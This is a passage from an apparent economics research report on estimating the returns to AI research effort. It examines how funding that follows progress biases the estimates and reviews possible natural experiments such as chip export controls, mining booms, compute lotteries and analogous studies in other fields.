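Setting η to zero gives the software-only case. In this example, the true λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, but a regression estimates λ at 0.8 because investors spent more when progress was fast. The table shows how the growth rate changes each time A doubles.

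| Forecast | True λ (0.5) | Overestimated λ (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chips (η = 0) | falls 7% | rises 15% |
| Chips grow with A (η = 0.5) | rises 11% | rises 52% |

With fixed chips, progress would fade, but the forecaster predicts acceleration, with a rise of 15%. That is close to the 11% rise that would occur if funding kept responding to progress, so the biased estimate could seem accurate until chips or money ran short. A forecaster who added the funding loop to the biased estimate would count the response twice and predict a rise of 52%.

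Funding also affects growth ratios based on authors or staff alone in another way, because these ratios come from a period when the number of chips per researcher rose every year. If AI systems did research on a fixed stock of chips, compute per unit of research labour would fall as the number of systems grew.

Forecasts that include funding require estimates of more than r. Cunningham and colleagues count five further quantities, including the effect of capability on economic output and the effect of experimental compute on algorithms. Forecasts that leave out the funding loops don't need these estimates, but past funding still affects their estimate of r.

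### Likely direction of error

The table gives the likely error in each estimate when a forecaster uses it as the return to AI research labour with compute held fixed. The direction of each error is a judgement based on the data and methods above, because nobody has measured how investment responds to AI progress.

| Estimate | r | Main exposure | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish, maximum likelihood | 0.83 | Volunteers may test more when progress is fast | Somewhat too high, but could be too low |
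| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish, growth ratio | 2.4 | Progress was probably slowing | Too high |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision and reinforcement learning | 1.44 and 1.58 | Omits compute; success drew authors into the count | Probably too high |
| Ho and Whitfill, author counts | 1.2 to 1.9 | Omits compute; assumes constant progress | Probably too high |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI data | 0.96 | Covers a funding boom; combines labour and compute | Probably too high, though the boom pulls it down |
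| Eth and Davidson | 1 to 4 | Relies on growth rates from a period of rising compute | Probably too high |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | Relies on computer vision data | Probably too high |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | Budgets that follow capability could produce this value by themselves | Unknown |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | Labour data come from successful labs; omits experimental compute | Unknown, because large errors oppose each other |

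## Candidate instruments and natural experiments in AI

Correcting these estimates requires a change in research effort that AI progress did not cause. Consider an invented example. Two groups of AI labs have the same algorithmic efficiency, which grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.10 a year in both, or about threefold. A fire then destroys a chip factory that supplies only the first group, whose research input falls by 30% relative to the second's. Its log growth drops to 0.94 a year, or about 2.6-fold, while the second group continues at 1.10. The effect of current effort is the proportional change in pace divided by the proportional change in research input, both in logarithms:

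λ = ln(0.94 / 1.10) / ln(0.70) ≈ 0.44

The instrument is whether a lab bought its chips from the factory that burned down. It isolates the difference in labs' effort that the fire caused, whereas an ordinary regression would use every difference in effort, including those that arose because some labs had already succeeded.

The answer remains correct if investors react to the slowdown. If the fire directly removes 25% of the first group's input, investors might then withdraw enough money to bring the loss to 30%. The pace of progress responds to the full loss, so the analyst divides the change in pace by 30%. In the equations for simultaneity bias, the feedback multiplies the fire's effects on effort and on progress by the same factor, 1/(1 − κλ), which cancels in the ratio.

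*Mining Causality* (Han, 2024) lists three conditions for a valid instrument. The instrument must shift the input (relevance), affect the outcome only through the input (exclusion), and be unrelated to other causes of the outcome (independence). Independence would fail if struggling labs had chosen the factory because it was cheap, and exclusion would fail if the shortage also made researchers look for different kinds of algorithms. Data can show whether an instrument is relevant, but Han calls exclusion fundamentally untestable unless an analyst has several instruments and can check whether they agree. Researchers mostly have to defend exclusion by argument, so it is unsurprising that Erdil and colleagues failed to find an instrument they trusted for software.

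### From λ to r

The fire gives λ but not the returns to research effort, r, which also depend on rising difficulty, β. With a λ of 0.44, r would be 1.47 if β were 0.3 and 0.73 if β were 0.6.

An earlier shock could identify β by changing A. Suppose the true β is 0.5 and the first group gets its chips back after two years. Both groups now have the same research input, but the first group's A is about 18% lower, so it has more of the easy discoveries left. Its log growth would be about 1.22 a year, against 1.10 for the second group. Dividing the difference in the logarithm of the pace by the difference in log A gives an estimated β of about 0.5, which makes r 0.88.

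The estimate of λ therefore also depends on when growth is measured. As the first group falls behind during the shortage, its remaining discoveries are easier than the second group's, so its pace partly recovers. Its growth over the first full year would average 0.973 instead of 0.94, and an analyst who ignored the gap in A would estimate λ at 0.34.

Labs that have fallen behind can also catch up by reading the leaders' papers, hiring their staff and studying their models, which makes them progress faster at a given level of effort. In the data, this copying looks the same as having easier discoveries left, so it would make the estimate of β too high and the estimate of r too low.

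### Local wages at four labs

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, appears to be the only attempt to use an instrument on data from frontier AI labs. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution, the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

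This elasticity affects what r means for a forecast with fixed compute. If the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, scarce experiments limit progress however many AI researchers there are. Acceleration then requires a negative β, meaning that discoveries get easier as A rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

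Their instrument for the ratio of wages to compute prices is the local wage for skilled labour, adjusted for exchange rates. They fit two models, one using total research compute and the other using the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the scale of its largest AI models.

| Measure of compute | Elasticity, ordinary regression | Elasticity, with instrument | First-stage F |
|---|---|---|---|
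| Total research compute | 2.58 | 2.77 | 125 |
| Number of near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.13 | 9.9 |

The F statistic measures how well the instrument predicts the price ratio, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. The instrument changes each estimate only slightly, so the two models still lead to opposite conclusions. With only four labs, the usual standard errors and F statistics are also unreliable.

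Neither version estimates r, because the regression's outcome is compute per employee and the regression does not include algorithmic efficiency. At given prices, a lab could choose the same mix of staff and chips whether its research was highly productive or useless.

An instrument also can't fix the compute data. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They use that ratio to define the number of near-frontier experiments, so that number is constant by assumption. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

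They defend the exclusion restriction by arguing that regional wage trends are unlikely to change how a global company does research in the short run. That is plausible for London in 2014, when AI labs employed few people, but less so for San Francisco in 2024, where AI companies had raised large sums and were competing for engineers. If the AI boom raised local wages, the instrument is partly a result of AI progress.

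The regressions also control for permanent differences between labs but not for the year. Skilled wages tended to rise over the decade while compute became cheaper, so the high first-stage F-statistic of 125 could largely reflect these two trends. Exchange rates are a better source of variation. The pound's fall after Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union made DeepMind's London staff cheaper in dollars for reasons unrelated to AI, but this was one event at one lab. The similarity between the ordinary and instrumented estimates is therefore weak evidence that reverse causality caused little bias, and Whitfill and Wu say they are still thinking about better instruments.

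### Candidates for estimating λ

None of the likely candidates combines a strong outside shift in research input at the leading labs with good data on their progress.

| Candidate | What it shifts | Effect on leading labs' research | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip prices before about 2018 | Compute, for everyone at once | Large but gradual | Efficiency records in a few fields |
| US chip export controls | Compute in China | Uncertain, and only in China | Openly available models, papers |
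| Cryptocurrency mining | Supply of cheaper chips | Probably very small | Papers |
| Visa rules | Number and location of researchers | Probably small | Papers, staff counts |
| Power and permit delays | Compute at particular sites | Possibly large | Model releases |
| Academic compute awards | Compute for university groups | Almost none | Papers |
| Chinese police purchases of facial recognition | Money and data for suppliers | Almost none | Registered software products |

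### Chip prices before AI dominated demand

AI researchers began using graphics processors (GPUs) in the late 2000s, after video games had created a large market for them. Computerworld's *Bitcoin mining leads an unexpected GPU gold rush* reports that GPUs for data centres made up $168 million of the $3.82 billion in GPU sales in 2015, or about 4%. By 2018, their share was about 17%. Until then, AI progress probably had little influence on chip prices, but today AI companies buy so many chips that their success can push prices up.

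The early fall in the price of compute gave AI researchers much more of it, but the fall was gradual and reached everyone, so an analyst would have to separate its effect from those of other steady changes over the same years. Comparing fields would help, since computer vision gained far more from GPUs than programs for logic problems did. But success also drew people into computer vision, so the comparison would mix the effect of more compute with the effect of more researchers.

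The exclusion restriction is also doubtful. Cheaper chips let labs do larger training runs as well as more experiments, and larger runs can raise measured efficiency without any new discoveries, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, instead use a sudden event in 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a margin that surprised the field. Using 171,394 papers, they compare AI conferences with a weighted combination of other computer science conferences. After the contest, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the comparison predicts.

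The contest result can't serve as an instrument for research effort because it was itself AI progress. It does provide rare evidence of how companies' investment responded to a breakthrough that few people expected. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of that response because they also rise when research becomes more productive.

The global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 mostly had causes outside AI, including demand for equipment to work from home, severe weather and trade disputes. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) suggests the shortage as one reason training compute for the largest models doubled only every 10 months, rather than every 6 months as in the overall trend. In Germany and Austria, shops sold GPUs for up to three times the recommended price in 2021. But the slower growth began in 2016, well before the shortage, and retail prices for gaming cards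 are weak evidence of what large labs paid. The pandemic also changed how researchers worked, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

### US export controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. These restrictions are the most promising of the large shocks because they affected one group of strong labs but not another. Concern about AI progress partly motivated the policy, but a Chinese lab could do little to influence its timing.

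It is unclear how much research input the controls removed. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first round. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judges that China has enough GPUs to match leading US training runs of about 100,000 chips, despite a large overall disadvantage. A country can match them by concentrating its chips on a few large runs, but this leaves fewer for experiments. The number of chips in the largest run could therefore be a poor measure of the lost research input. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, analyse what the rules imply for individual chips, which could help measure how much each round tightened supply.

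The main threat to the exclusion restriction is that compute scarcity may change what researchers work on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, find that Chinese research on compression, efficient fine-tuning and other ways of saving compute grew relative to US research after the 2022 controls. If scarcity directs researchers towards efficiency, A can keep growing quickly even though total research input has fallen.

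If such a change of direction raised the first group's pace by 10% in the invented example, the group's log growth would be 1.03 instead of 0.94, and the estimate of λ would fall from 0.44 to 0.17. If it raised the pace by 20%, the estimate would be slightly negative, and an analyst might conclude that cutting research input speeds up research.

Jin and colleagues' evidence for a change of direction is only suggestive. They compare numbers of papers rather than shares, so the gap would also have widened if Chinese AI research of every kind had grown faster. Their search terms include methods for adapting language models, and interest in these rose everywhere after ChatGPT. They also find that copying of language-model software rose more among Chinese developers than among US developers around major policy announcements. But they infer a developer's region from the time of day, and copying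 software isn't the same as doing research.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) disputes that US chip export controls made Chinese labs more efficient, because leading US companies also constantly improve performance within fixed compute budgets. This is a good reason not to credit the controls with everything DeepSeek achieved, but ruling out a smaller effect would require comparing DeepSeek's progress with what it would have achieved with more chips.

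OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls, so a comparison of Chinese and US research before and after October 2022 would mix the effects of China's loss of chips with those of the US funding boom that followed ChatGPT. The later rounds of controls avoid this overlap, but by then Chinese companies had reason to stockpile chips in advance.

The controls may also have affected the data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners became more secretive about their systems to avoid US scrutiny, especially if they used smuggled chips. It finds no lasting decline in its coverage, but it covers only 10% to 20% of China's total computing performance. In the invented example, if the first group's reported input fell by 50% when its real input fell by 30%, λ would appear to be 0.23.

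*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares the financial performance of companies subject to controls with that of similar companies that were not. Estimating λ in the same way would require yearly figures for each company's research input and algorithmic efficiency.

Controls can also take away AI research labour. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an order that required the developer of the Mythos and Fable models to get a licence before transferring them to any foreign person. The company couldn't screen users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. An analyst could compare research teams that relied on these models with teams that used a rival's. The loss of research labour would be hard to measure, though, because the affected teams could switch to a rival's model.

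### Cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners sometimes buy or rent the same chips as AI researchers, in response to coin prices. Malong, a Chinese company building an image-recognition system, said that a hardware order had arrived four weeks late (*Why AI and cryptocurrency are making one type of computer chip scarce*, WRAL TechWire, 2018). The chips cost about 15% more than six months earlier, and the company blamed miners.

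*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) studies a more recent case. In May 2026 miners received software for Pearl, a cryptocurrency that its promoters advertised as doing useful AI computation. Within two weeks, rents for budget GPUs on the marketplace vast.ai rose by 38%, and the share of machines in use rose from 57% to 94%. Rents for data-centre GPUs, which miners used less, rose by 15% over the same period. Basu attributes that 15% to general demand for AI, subtracts it from the 38%, and attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to mining.

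That figure could be too low, because some miners used data-centre GPUs and some researchers probably moved to them when budget GPUs became expensive. Both would raise prices in the comparison group. The figure could be too high if demand for budget GPUs was growing faster for other reasons, although prices had been stable for the previous six months.

Even if the figure were correct, it would imply only a small effect on research. If a 1% rise in rents reduces researchers' use of GPUs by 0.5%, a 23% rise reduces it by about 10%. With a λ of 0.44, the pace of their research would fall by less than 5%, and only for as long as mining remained profitable. Higher rents would hardly affect leading labs, which mostly use data-centre chips under longer contracts.

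Coin prices are also not entirely independent of AI. Enthusiasm about AI may have helped raise Pearl's price, since its promoters presented it as an AI project. Low interest rates can also raise both cryptocurrency prices and investment in AI start-ups, so a mining boom may coincide with a funding boom that offsets the higher cost of chips for those start-ups.

The end of a cryptocurrency mining boom gives researchers more compute. In September 2022 Ethereum, a major network, switched to a system that needs far less computation. *The Fate of GPU Prices and What It Means for AI* predicted that this would reduce demand for GPUs. The switch would have been a useful natural experiment if the first export controls and ChatGPT had not followed within eleven weeks.

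### Visas, power and permits

Visa rules change the number of researchers and where they work. The United States has for years used a lottery to ration H-1B visas for skilled workers, so an individual applicant's success is largely luck. But luck averages out at a large lab. If a lab with 2,000 employees entered 100 candidates who each had a one-in-three chance, the number of successes would typically vary by about five, or 0.25% of staff. The lab could also employ unsuccessful candidates in another country. The lottery matters more to small start-ups, but few of them have a measurable record of algorithmic efficiency.

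Changes in policy affect more people at once, but they also change how people work. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, find that as tensions with China grew, the productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8% to 11% and more of them left. Formal policy changes alone don't explain the pattern, which they attribute to a chilling effect from perceived hostility. If researchers who stay also become less productive, an analyst who attributes the whole slowdown to lost staff will overestimate λ.

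Delays in power supply or building permits could have a larger effect, since a single site may hold a large share of a company's chips. The most useful delays would have an accidental local cause, such as a failed transformer or a lawsuit over a planning decision. Ordinary delays are less useful because grid queues are longest where many companies want data centres at once, so the queues are partly a result of AI's success. Companies that foresee a delay can also rent chips elsewhere.

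A company can also protect its research by cutting other uses of compute. Local records may show when a data centre opened, but they usually don't show whether the missing chips would have run experiments, trained a final model or served customers. A sharp cut to one research activity may not reduce total research input much. For example, OpenAI's researchers quickly reused most of the chips that the Astra restriction freed.

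### Compute awarded by formula, score or lottery

Universities often get computing time through public competitions, some of which award different amounts for reasons unrelated to a project's prospects. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, use the rules of XSEDE, a US network of supercomputers. A committee first estimated how much time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Administrators then used a formula to reduce the awards until the total matched supply. Two similar projects could therefore receive different shares of what they needed if one applied in a busier quarter.

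Boudou and McKeon compare 711 projects, controlling for the committee's recommendation and for the share of funding from the National Science Foundation, which also entered the formula. A project that received 10 percentage points more of its recommended time produced about 15% more papers. The average project received 90%, so a rise to 100% means 11% more compute, a smaller percentage gain than the gain in papers.

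A response that large is surprising, since most scientists need more than computing time to write a paper. Part of it may come from how Boudou and McKeon count papers. They include papers that acknowledge XSEDE or that researchers reported to it, and a group that does more of its computing there may credit it more often. Papers from projects with more computing time also received fewer citations. Most of the projects were in fields such as materials science and biophysics, so the result doesn't give λ for AI.

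Canada's national competition includes AI but has a less useful rule. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) refused ordinary processor time to applications that scored below 2.1 out of 5. In principle, an analyst could compare projects just above and just below the cutoff. But the average score was 3.9, so probably few projects were near it, and those refused could still use spare capacity.

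For GPUs, which matter more to AI, the Alliance also considers a group's size and previous GPU use, so groups that have already expanded are better placed to get more. A sudden increase in supply may be more informative than the scores. Between 2024 and 2025, the Alliance's GPU capacity roughly tripled and its awards grew 2.7-fold, although applicants still received only 31% of what they asked for.

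Britain has come closer to a true lottery. Startup Mag reports that one route to the government's AI Research Resource can use partial randomisation to choose among applications of middling quality. According to the funding agency UKRI, this route offers about 2 million GPU hours, with 50,000 to 150,000 for each six-month project. That is enough for 13 to 40 projects, only some of which would be chosen at random. The largest awards equal about 34 GPUs running continuously for six months.

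Paper and citation counts are the easiest outcomes to collect for academic projects, but they measure algorithmic efficiency poorly because they don't show how much compute a new method saves. Two studies report correlations between compute and these counts. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that institutions with more computing power publish more papers on large general-purpose models and receive more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) finds that compute explains little of the variation in citations among papers on language processing.

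### Facial recognition in China

The best causal evidence from within AI concerns Chinese companies that sell facial recognition to the police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) shows that local police forces buy more of this technology after political unrest. Unrest depends partly on the weather, which AI progress can't affect, so the paper uses local weather to isolate purchases that AI progress didn't cause.

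Beraja and colleagues follow companies before and after their first contract with police in an area with unusually high recent unrest. Before the contract, these companies' software output was not growing unusually fast. Two years afterwards, they had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. The increase included products for commercial customers. The results were similar when the researchers used the weather to predict which areas would have unrest.

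This is good evidence that outside demand can raise an AI company's output. We can't estimate λ from it, because the study doesn't report how much the contracts increased research input. If a contract doubled a company's research input and affected output in no other way, a 48.6% increase in output would imply an elasticity of about 0.57. If research input rose by only 48.6%, the elasticity would be 1.

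The contracts also affect output by giving companies access to government data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compares contracts with police forces that had many surveillance cameras to contracts with forces that had few. Companies with the data-rich contracts went on to develop significantly more commercial software. Police purchases therefore violate the exclusion restriction when used as an instrument for research staff and compute. The paper also measures output by counting registered products, most of which apply existing methods rather than make algorithms more efficient.

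### Few labs and shared findings

A shock at the frontier would affect very few organisations. If it hits one of four labs, that lab has a one-in-four chance of progressing most slowly even if the shock has no effect. If it hits three of six labs, those three would be the slowest 5% of the time by chance, because there are 20 ways to choose three labs from six. Additional years of data help less than additional labs, because a lab's good or bad fortune tends to last.

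The effect would also be small compared with the error in measuring progress. In the invented example, a 30% cut in research input reduces log growth by 0.16 a year. The standard error of that difference would have to be 0.08 or less for the difference to be at least two standard errors from zero. Epoch AI's 95% interval for growth in efficiency, 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, is about 3.8 wide on the same log scale. Some of that uncertainty would cancel in a comparison between labs, but probably not nearly enough to detect the effect.

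Labs also learn from one another, which makes a shock look less harmful than it is. Suppose half of the first group's progress comes from findings it copies, and the shortage affects only the other half. Its log growth would fall from 1.10 to 1.02 instead of 0.94, and the estimate of λ would be 0.21 instead of 0.44. If the second group also relied on discoveries that the first group could no longer make, it would slow down too, and the difference would shrink further. Beraja and colleagues found no harm to companies without police contracts and some signs of benefit. Such benefits would make a comparison between companies understate the total effect.

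Even labs that publish their methods keep much of their research input secret. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, worth about $5.6 million. Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to a US House committee that these figures cover only the final training run and leave out hundreds of earlier experiments. Those experiments are the research input needed to estimate λ.

Finally, an instrument measures only the effect of the input it changes, and only for the people it affects. In *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, respondents were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about compute. A chip shortage could have little effect on many of them and a large effect on the few whose work depends on big experiments. It also changes compute but not staff, so it does not reveal the separate effect of research labour. If compute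 has a weight of two-thirds in research input, a 30% cut in compute reduces total input by only 21%, and the growth rates in the example then imply a λ of 0.66 for staff and compute together.

Labs that lose compute are also likely to cancel their least promising experiments first, so a modest cut may show only what those experiments were worth. Automated research could instead multiply research labour many times. A hundredfold increase in research input would make progress 7.6 times as fast if λ stayed at 0.44, but only 4.4 times as fast if λ fell to 0.2 after the first tenfold increase. A 30% cut would give the same estimate in both cases.

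## What outside shocks to effort showed in other fields

Wars, grant rules and tax changes have shifted effort in other fields for reasons that had little to do with how promising the work was. The closest parallel to the AI problem comes from manufacturing. The cost of making a product usually falls as total output accumulates. This is called the learning curve or experience curve. Theodore Wright described it for aircraft in 1936, and many later studies have also found that costs fall by about 20% each time cumulative output doubles. Governments use such figures to justify subsidising a young technology until it is cheap enough to compete. But a cheaper product sells more, so falling costs also raise output.

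### Learning rates without any learning

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, shows that this can produce a learning curve even if nobody learns. Suppose learning lowers costs by b% for each 1% of extra cumulative output, while everything else, such as research or ideas from other industries, lowers them at a steady rate h. Prices follow costs. Demand grows at a rate z for outside reasons and rises by a further ε% when the price falls by 1%. If all these rates are constant, a regression of cost on cumulative output gives:

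measured learning coefficient = (h + b · z) / (ε · h + z)

For a typical industry, Nordhaus sets h at 1% a year, z at 4% a year and ε at 1. If b is zero, the measured coefficient is 0.2, so costs appear to fall by 13% with each doubling of cumulative output. If b is 0.25, the measured coefficient is 0.4, and an analyst expects each doubling to cut costs by 24% when the true effect is 16%. There is no error if h is zero. Otherwise, the estimate is too high as long as ε · b is below 1. If b is 0.25, that means any price elasticity below 4.

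The formula also shows that reverse causality is only part of the problem. If there were no learning and demand did not respond to price at all, the measured coefficient would be 0.25, even higher than 0.2, because the regression would still attribute cost reductions with other causes to experience. Demand's response to price distorts the estimate most when demand has no other source of growth. With z at zero, the measured coefficient is 1/ε whatever the true b, just as the growth ratio for AI is 1/η when research budgets depend only on capability.

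Adding a steady time trend to the regression fails to separate the effect of experience from cost reductions that have nothing to do with it. Cumulative output is a running total, which smooths out the ups and downs of yearly production, so its logarithm is close to a straight line and hard to distinguish from the trend. When Nordhaus added a trend using US business data for 1948 to 2007, the learning coefficient rose from 0.28 to 2.15, which would mean that each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 77%. Across 34 industries, the estimates with and without a trend had a correlation of 0.009.

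### Factories in the Second World War

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found a case that avoids both problems. US military production in the Second World War depended on what the armed forces needed, and it rose steeply before falling. Defence spending grew almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. In March 1942, the War Production Board revised its rules for placing contracts, putting speed of delivery first and leaving out price. A review board wrote in 1943 that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

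The fall in production helps separate the effects of current output, cumulative output and time, which usually all rise together in peacetime data. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour needed for each car kept falling. During the war, the correlation between cumulative output and time was between 0.59 and 0.86, depending on the dataset. A time trend therefore left 27% to 65% of the variation in cumulative output unexplained, compared with 5% in Erdil and colleagues' US productivity data.

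Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets, partly from Ford's archive and a formerly classified handbook. They estimated the effect of experience with and without a time trend, and calculated how much of the average cost decline the trend explained. The last column below shows the part the trend did not explain.

| Data | Measure of cost | Learning coefficient, no trend | Learning coefficient, with trend | Share of decline from experience |
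|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labour per unit | 0.253 | 0.217 | 67% |
| 523 military products, each at two dates | Unit cost | 0.098 | 0.055 | 40% |
| 7 groups of War Department contracts | Price index | 0.189 | 0.106 | 46% |

Experience and the outside trend thus mattered about equally. Leaving out the trend makes the learning coefficient 17% too high in the first dataset and 78% too high in the other two. Wartime demand barely responded to cost, so these errors come from the missing trend. Lafond and colleagues have no peacetime estimate for the same products, so their figures don't show how much larger the errors would have been if demand had responded to cost as it ordinarily does.

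Demand may have depended partly on cost. A productive supplier could hope for further orders, and the military may have favoured the cheaper of two similar aircraft. Lafond and colleagues argue that this mattered little because most US manufacturers were already doing war work at close to full capacity, which left the government few suppliers to choose from.

The experience coefficient may include the effects of machinery and research. Factories bought machinery as orders grew, and an earlier study of Liberty cargo ships found that new equipment explained much of what had looked like learning. Military research also expanded quickly as production grew, but no monthly research figures exist for individual products. The result for contract prices is too imprecise to rule out zero when a trend is included, and it vanishes if each group of contracts has its own trend.

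### Medical research grants

Studies of research spending are closer to the question about AI, and the best-designed one is about the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each committee of scientists ranks the proposals in one scientific area. The institute responsible for a disease then funds the proposals assigned to it in order of rank until its money runs out. Whether a proposal falls just above or just below that cutoff is largely luck.

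Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, add up this luck for each combination of disease, scientific area and year. Suppose five cancer proposals on cell signalling, at $2 million each, are close to the cutoff. If chance decided, half would win on average, bringing the area $5 million. If two win, the area receives $1 million less than expected. The researchers use these unexpected gains and losses as the instrument for an area's total funding.

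An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants. Azoulay and colleagues counted all patents related to the area's research, including those that don't cite NIH work. If public grants had only replaced research that companies would have funded anyway, this total would not have risen.

An ordinary regression gave a similar estimate after controlling for lasting differences between research areas and for changes affecting a whole disease or a whole science. The estimates may be close because the NIH's rules make it hard for money to follow success, so reverse causality could still be a larger problem in other research funding. After the cancer drug Gleevec succeeded, companies and the NIH both had reason to spend more on cell signalling. But to fund the 20 best cancer proposals on cell signalling,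 the National Cancer Institute would first have had to fund the 19 best from every other scientific area, which it probably could not afford. AI investors face no such constraint, so their money can follow success more easily.

The main doubt about the instrument is whether luck decides which proposals near the cutoff get funded. One area's borderline proposals might be better than another's, and their quality would then affect both the funding and the later patents. Azoulay and colleagues report that the windfalls look random once they include their controls.

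### Federal research budgets

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) study US government research as a whole. According to Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, they identified 218 large budget changes at the five agencies most responsible for research and read historical records to find out why each happened. They excluded changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as extra research spending in a recession, and kept the others, such as the expansion of space research during the rivalry with the Soviet Union. A 1% increase in the accumulated stock of government research raised national productivity by about 0.2% after roughly 8 to 15 years.

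The result was similar when Fieldhouse and Mertens used all the data. This suggests that responses to the business cycle caused little bias, but it is much weaker evidence about responses to promising research. Clancy gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. It alarmed American politicians, but it also showed that spaceflight was feasible, so they may have raised spending partly because they expected the research to succeed. Sorting budget changes by economic motive would not remove this bias. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to account for it using the stock prices of innovative industries, which should rise when investors expect new technology to be profitable.

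The 0.2, like r, measures how far productivity eventually rises with research. Erdil and colleagues use a growth ratio to estimate r at 0.27 for the US economy. The return to all research could well be higher than 0.2, because the government pays for only part of US research and 15 years may be too short for the full effect. But the 0.2 may include gains from private research that public money attracted. The two figures give no sign that reverse causality has made the growth ratio for the US economy far too high.

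About 70 years of data from one country is a small sample, so Dyèvre (2024) compares individual firms instead. According to Clancy, Dyèvre uses patents to identify which agencies' research is relevant to each firm. A solar panel manufacturer, for example, is likely to benefit from the Department of Energy's research in years when the department is also patenting solar technology. When relevant government research grows by 1%, a firm's productivity is about 0.024% higher five years later. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.2, which refers to the accumulated stock of research rather than annual spending.

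### Defence research and tax credits

Wars and foreign threats also change research budgets for reasons unrelated to what scientists are about to discover. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. Because governments may choose which industries to support based on those industries' prospects, the paper uses the predicted change in an industry's defence research as its instrument, rather than all the government money the industry received.

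Clancy reports that a permanent 1% increase in an industry's defence research raises its productivity growth by 0.08% in the long run. Countries that spend more on defence research also tend to spend more on civilian research, with a correlation of 0.29, so the estimate may include some of the effect of civilian research. Armies also buy equipment from the industries whose research they fund. If larger orders raise productivity, as they did in wartime factories, the estimate also includes some of that gain. Fieldhouse and Mertens, by contrast, find that US defence research has almost no long-run effect on productivity.

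Tax credits change the cost of research directly. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used changes in US federal and state tax incentives, which affected some firms more than others. They found that a firm's research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm, because other firms also used its findings. This approach would fail if states introduced credits because their technology firms were already thriving.

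Azoulay and colleagues found spillovers of a similar size in medicine, where half of the patents that resulted from grants were for diseases other than the one funded. Comparing funded and unfunded groups would miss much of this benefit, as it would for AI labs that copy one another.

A firm's own gain from research can also overstate progress in its field. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used several methods, including instrumental variables, to estimate how strongly US manufacturers' output responded to their research between 1976 and 2018. They found that the response had risen substantially. The return on an extra dollar of research had doubled since the 1970s, although productivity growth in the wider economy had stagnated. Their explanation is that firms' innovations increasingly make rivals' products obsolete, so each firm gains a lot from research but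 loses the gain sooner. AI labs also take customers from one another when they release better models. A study that measured their progress by revenue could therefore exaggerate how much research advances the field, even if it removed reverse causality.

### Why the instrumented estimate can be higher

In these studies, the ordinary estimate was too high for learning curves, but for medical grants and federal budgets it was close to the estimate from outside variation. If money follows success, using an instrument should lower the estimate, but the estimate can stay the same or rise because the instrument also changes or removes other errors.

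Measurement error is the simplest reason. Random mistakes in recording research input push the ordinary estimate towards zero. In the earlier example, where the true λ is 0.5 and funding follows success, the ordinary estimate is 0.80. If half of the variation in the recorded figures is random error, it falls to 0.40. An instrument that is unrelated to the recording errors still gives 0.5, which is higher than the ordinary estimate even though funding follows success. If 37.5% of the variation is error, the ordinary estimate is exactly 0.5. An analyst who compared the two estimates would then find no difference and might wrongly conclude that funding doesn't respond to progress.

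Public money can also move in the opposite direction from private money. A government may spend more on research in a recession, or support an industry because its companies have cut back. Public funding is then highest when progress is likely to be slow, so an ordinary regression of progress on public funding underestimates the funding's effect, whatever private investors do.

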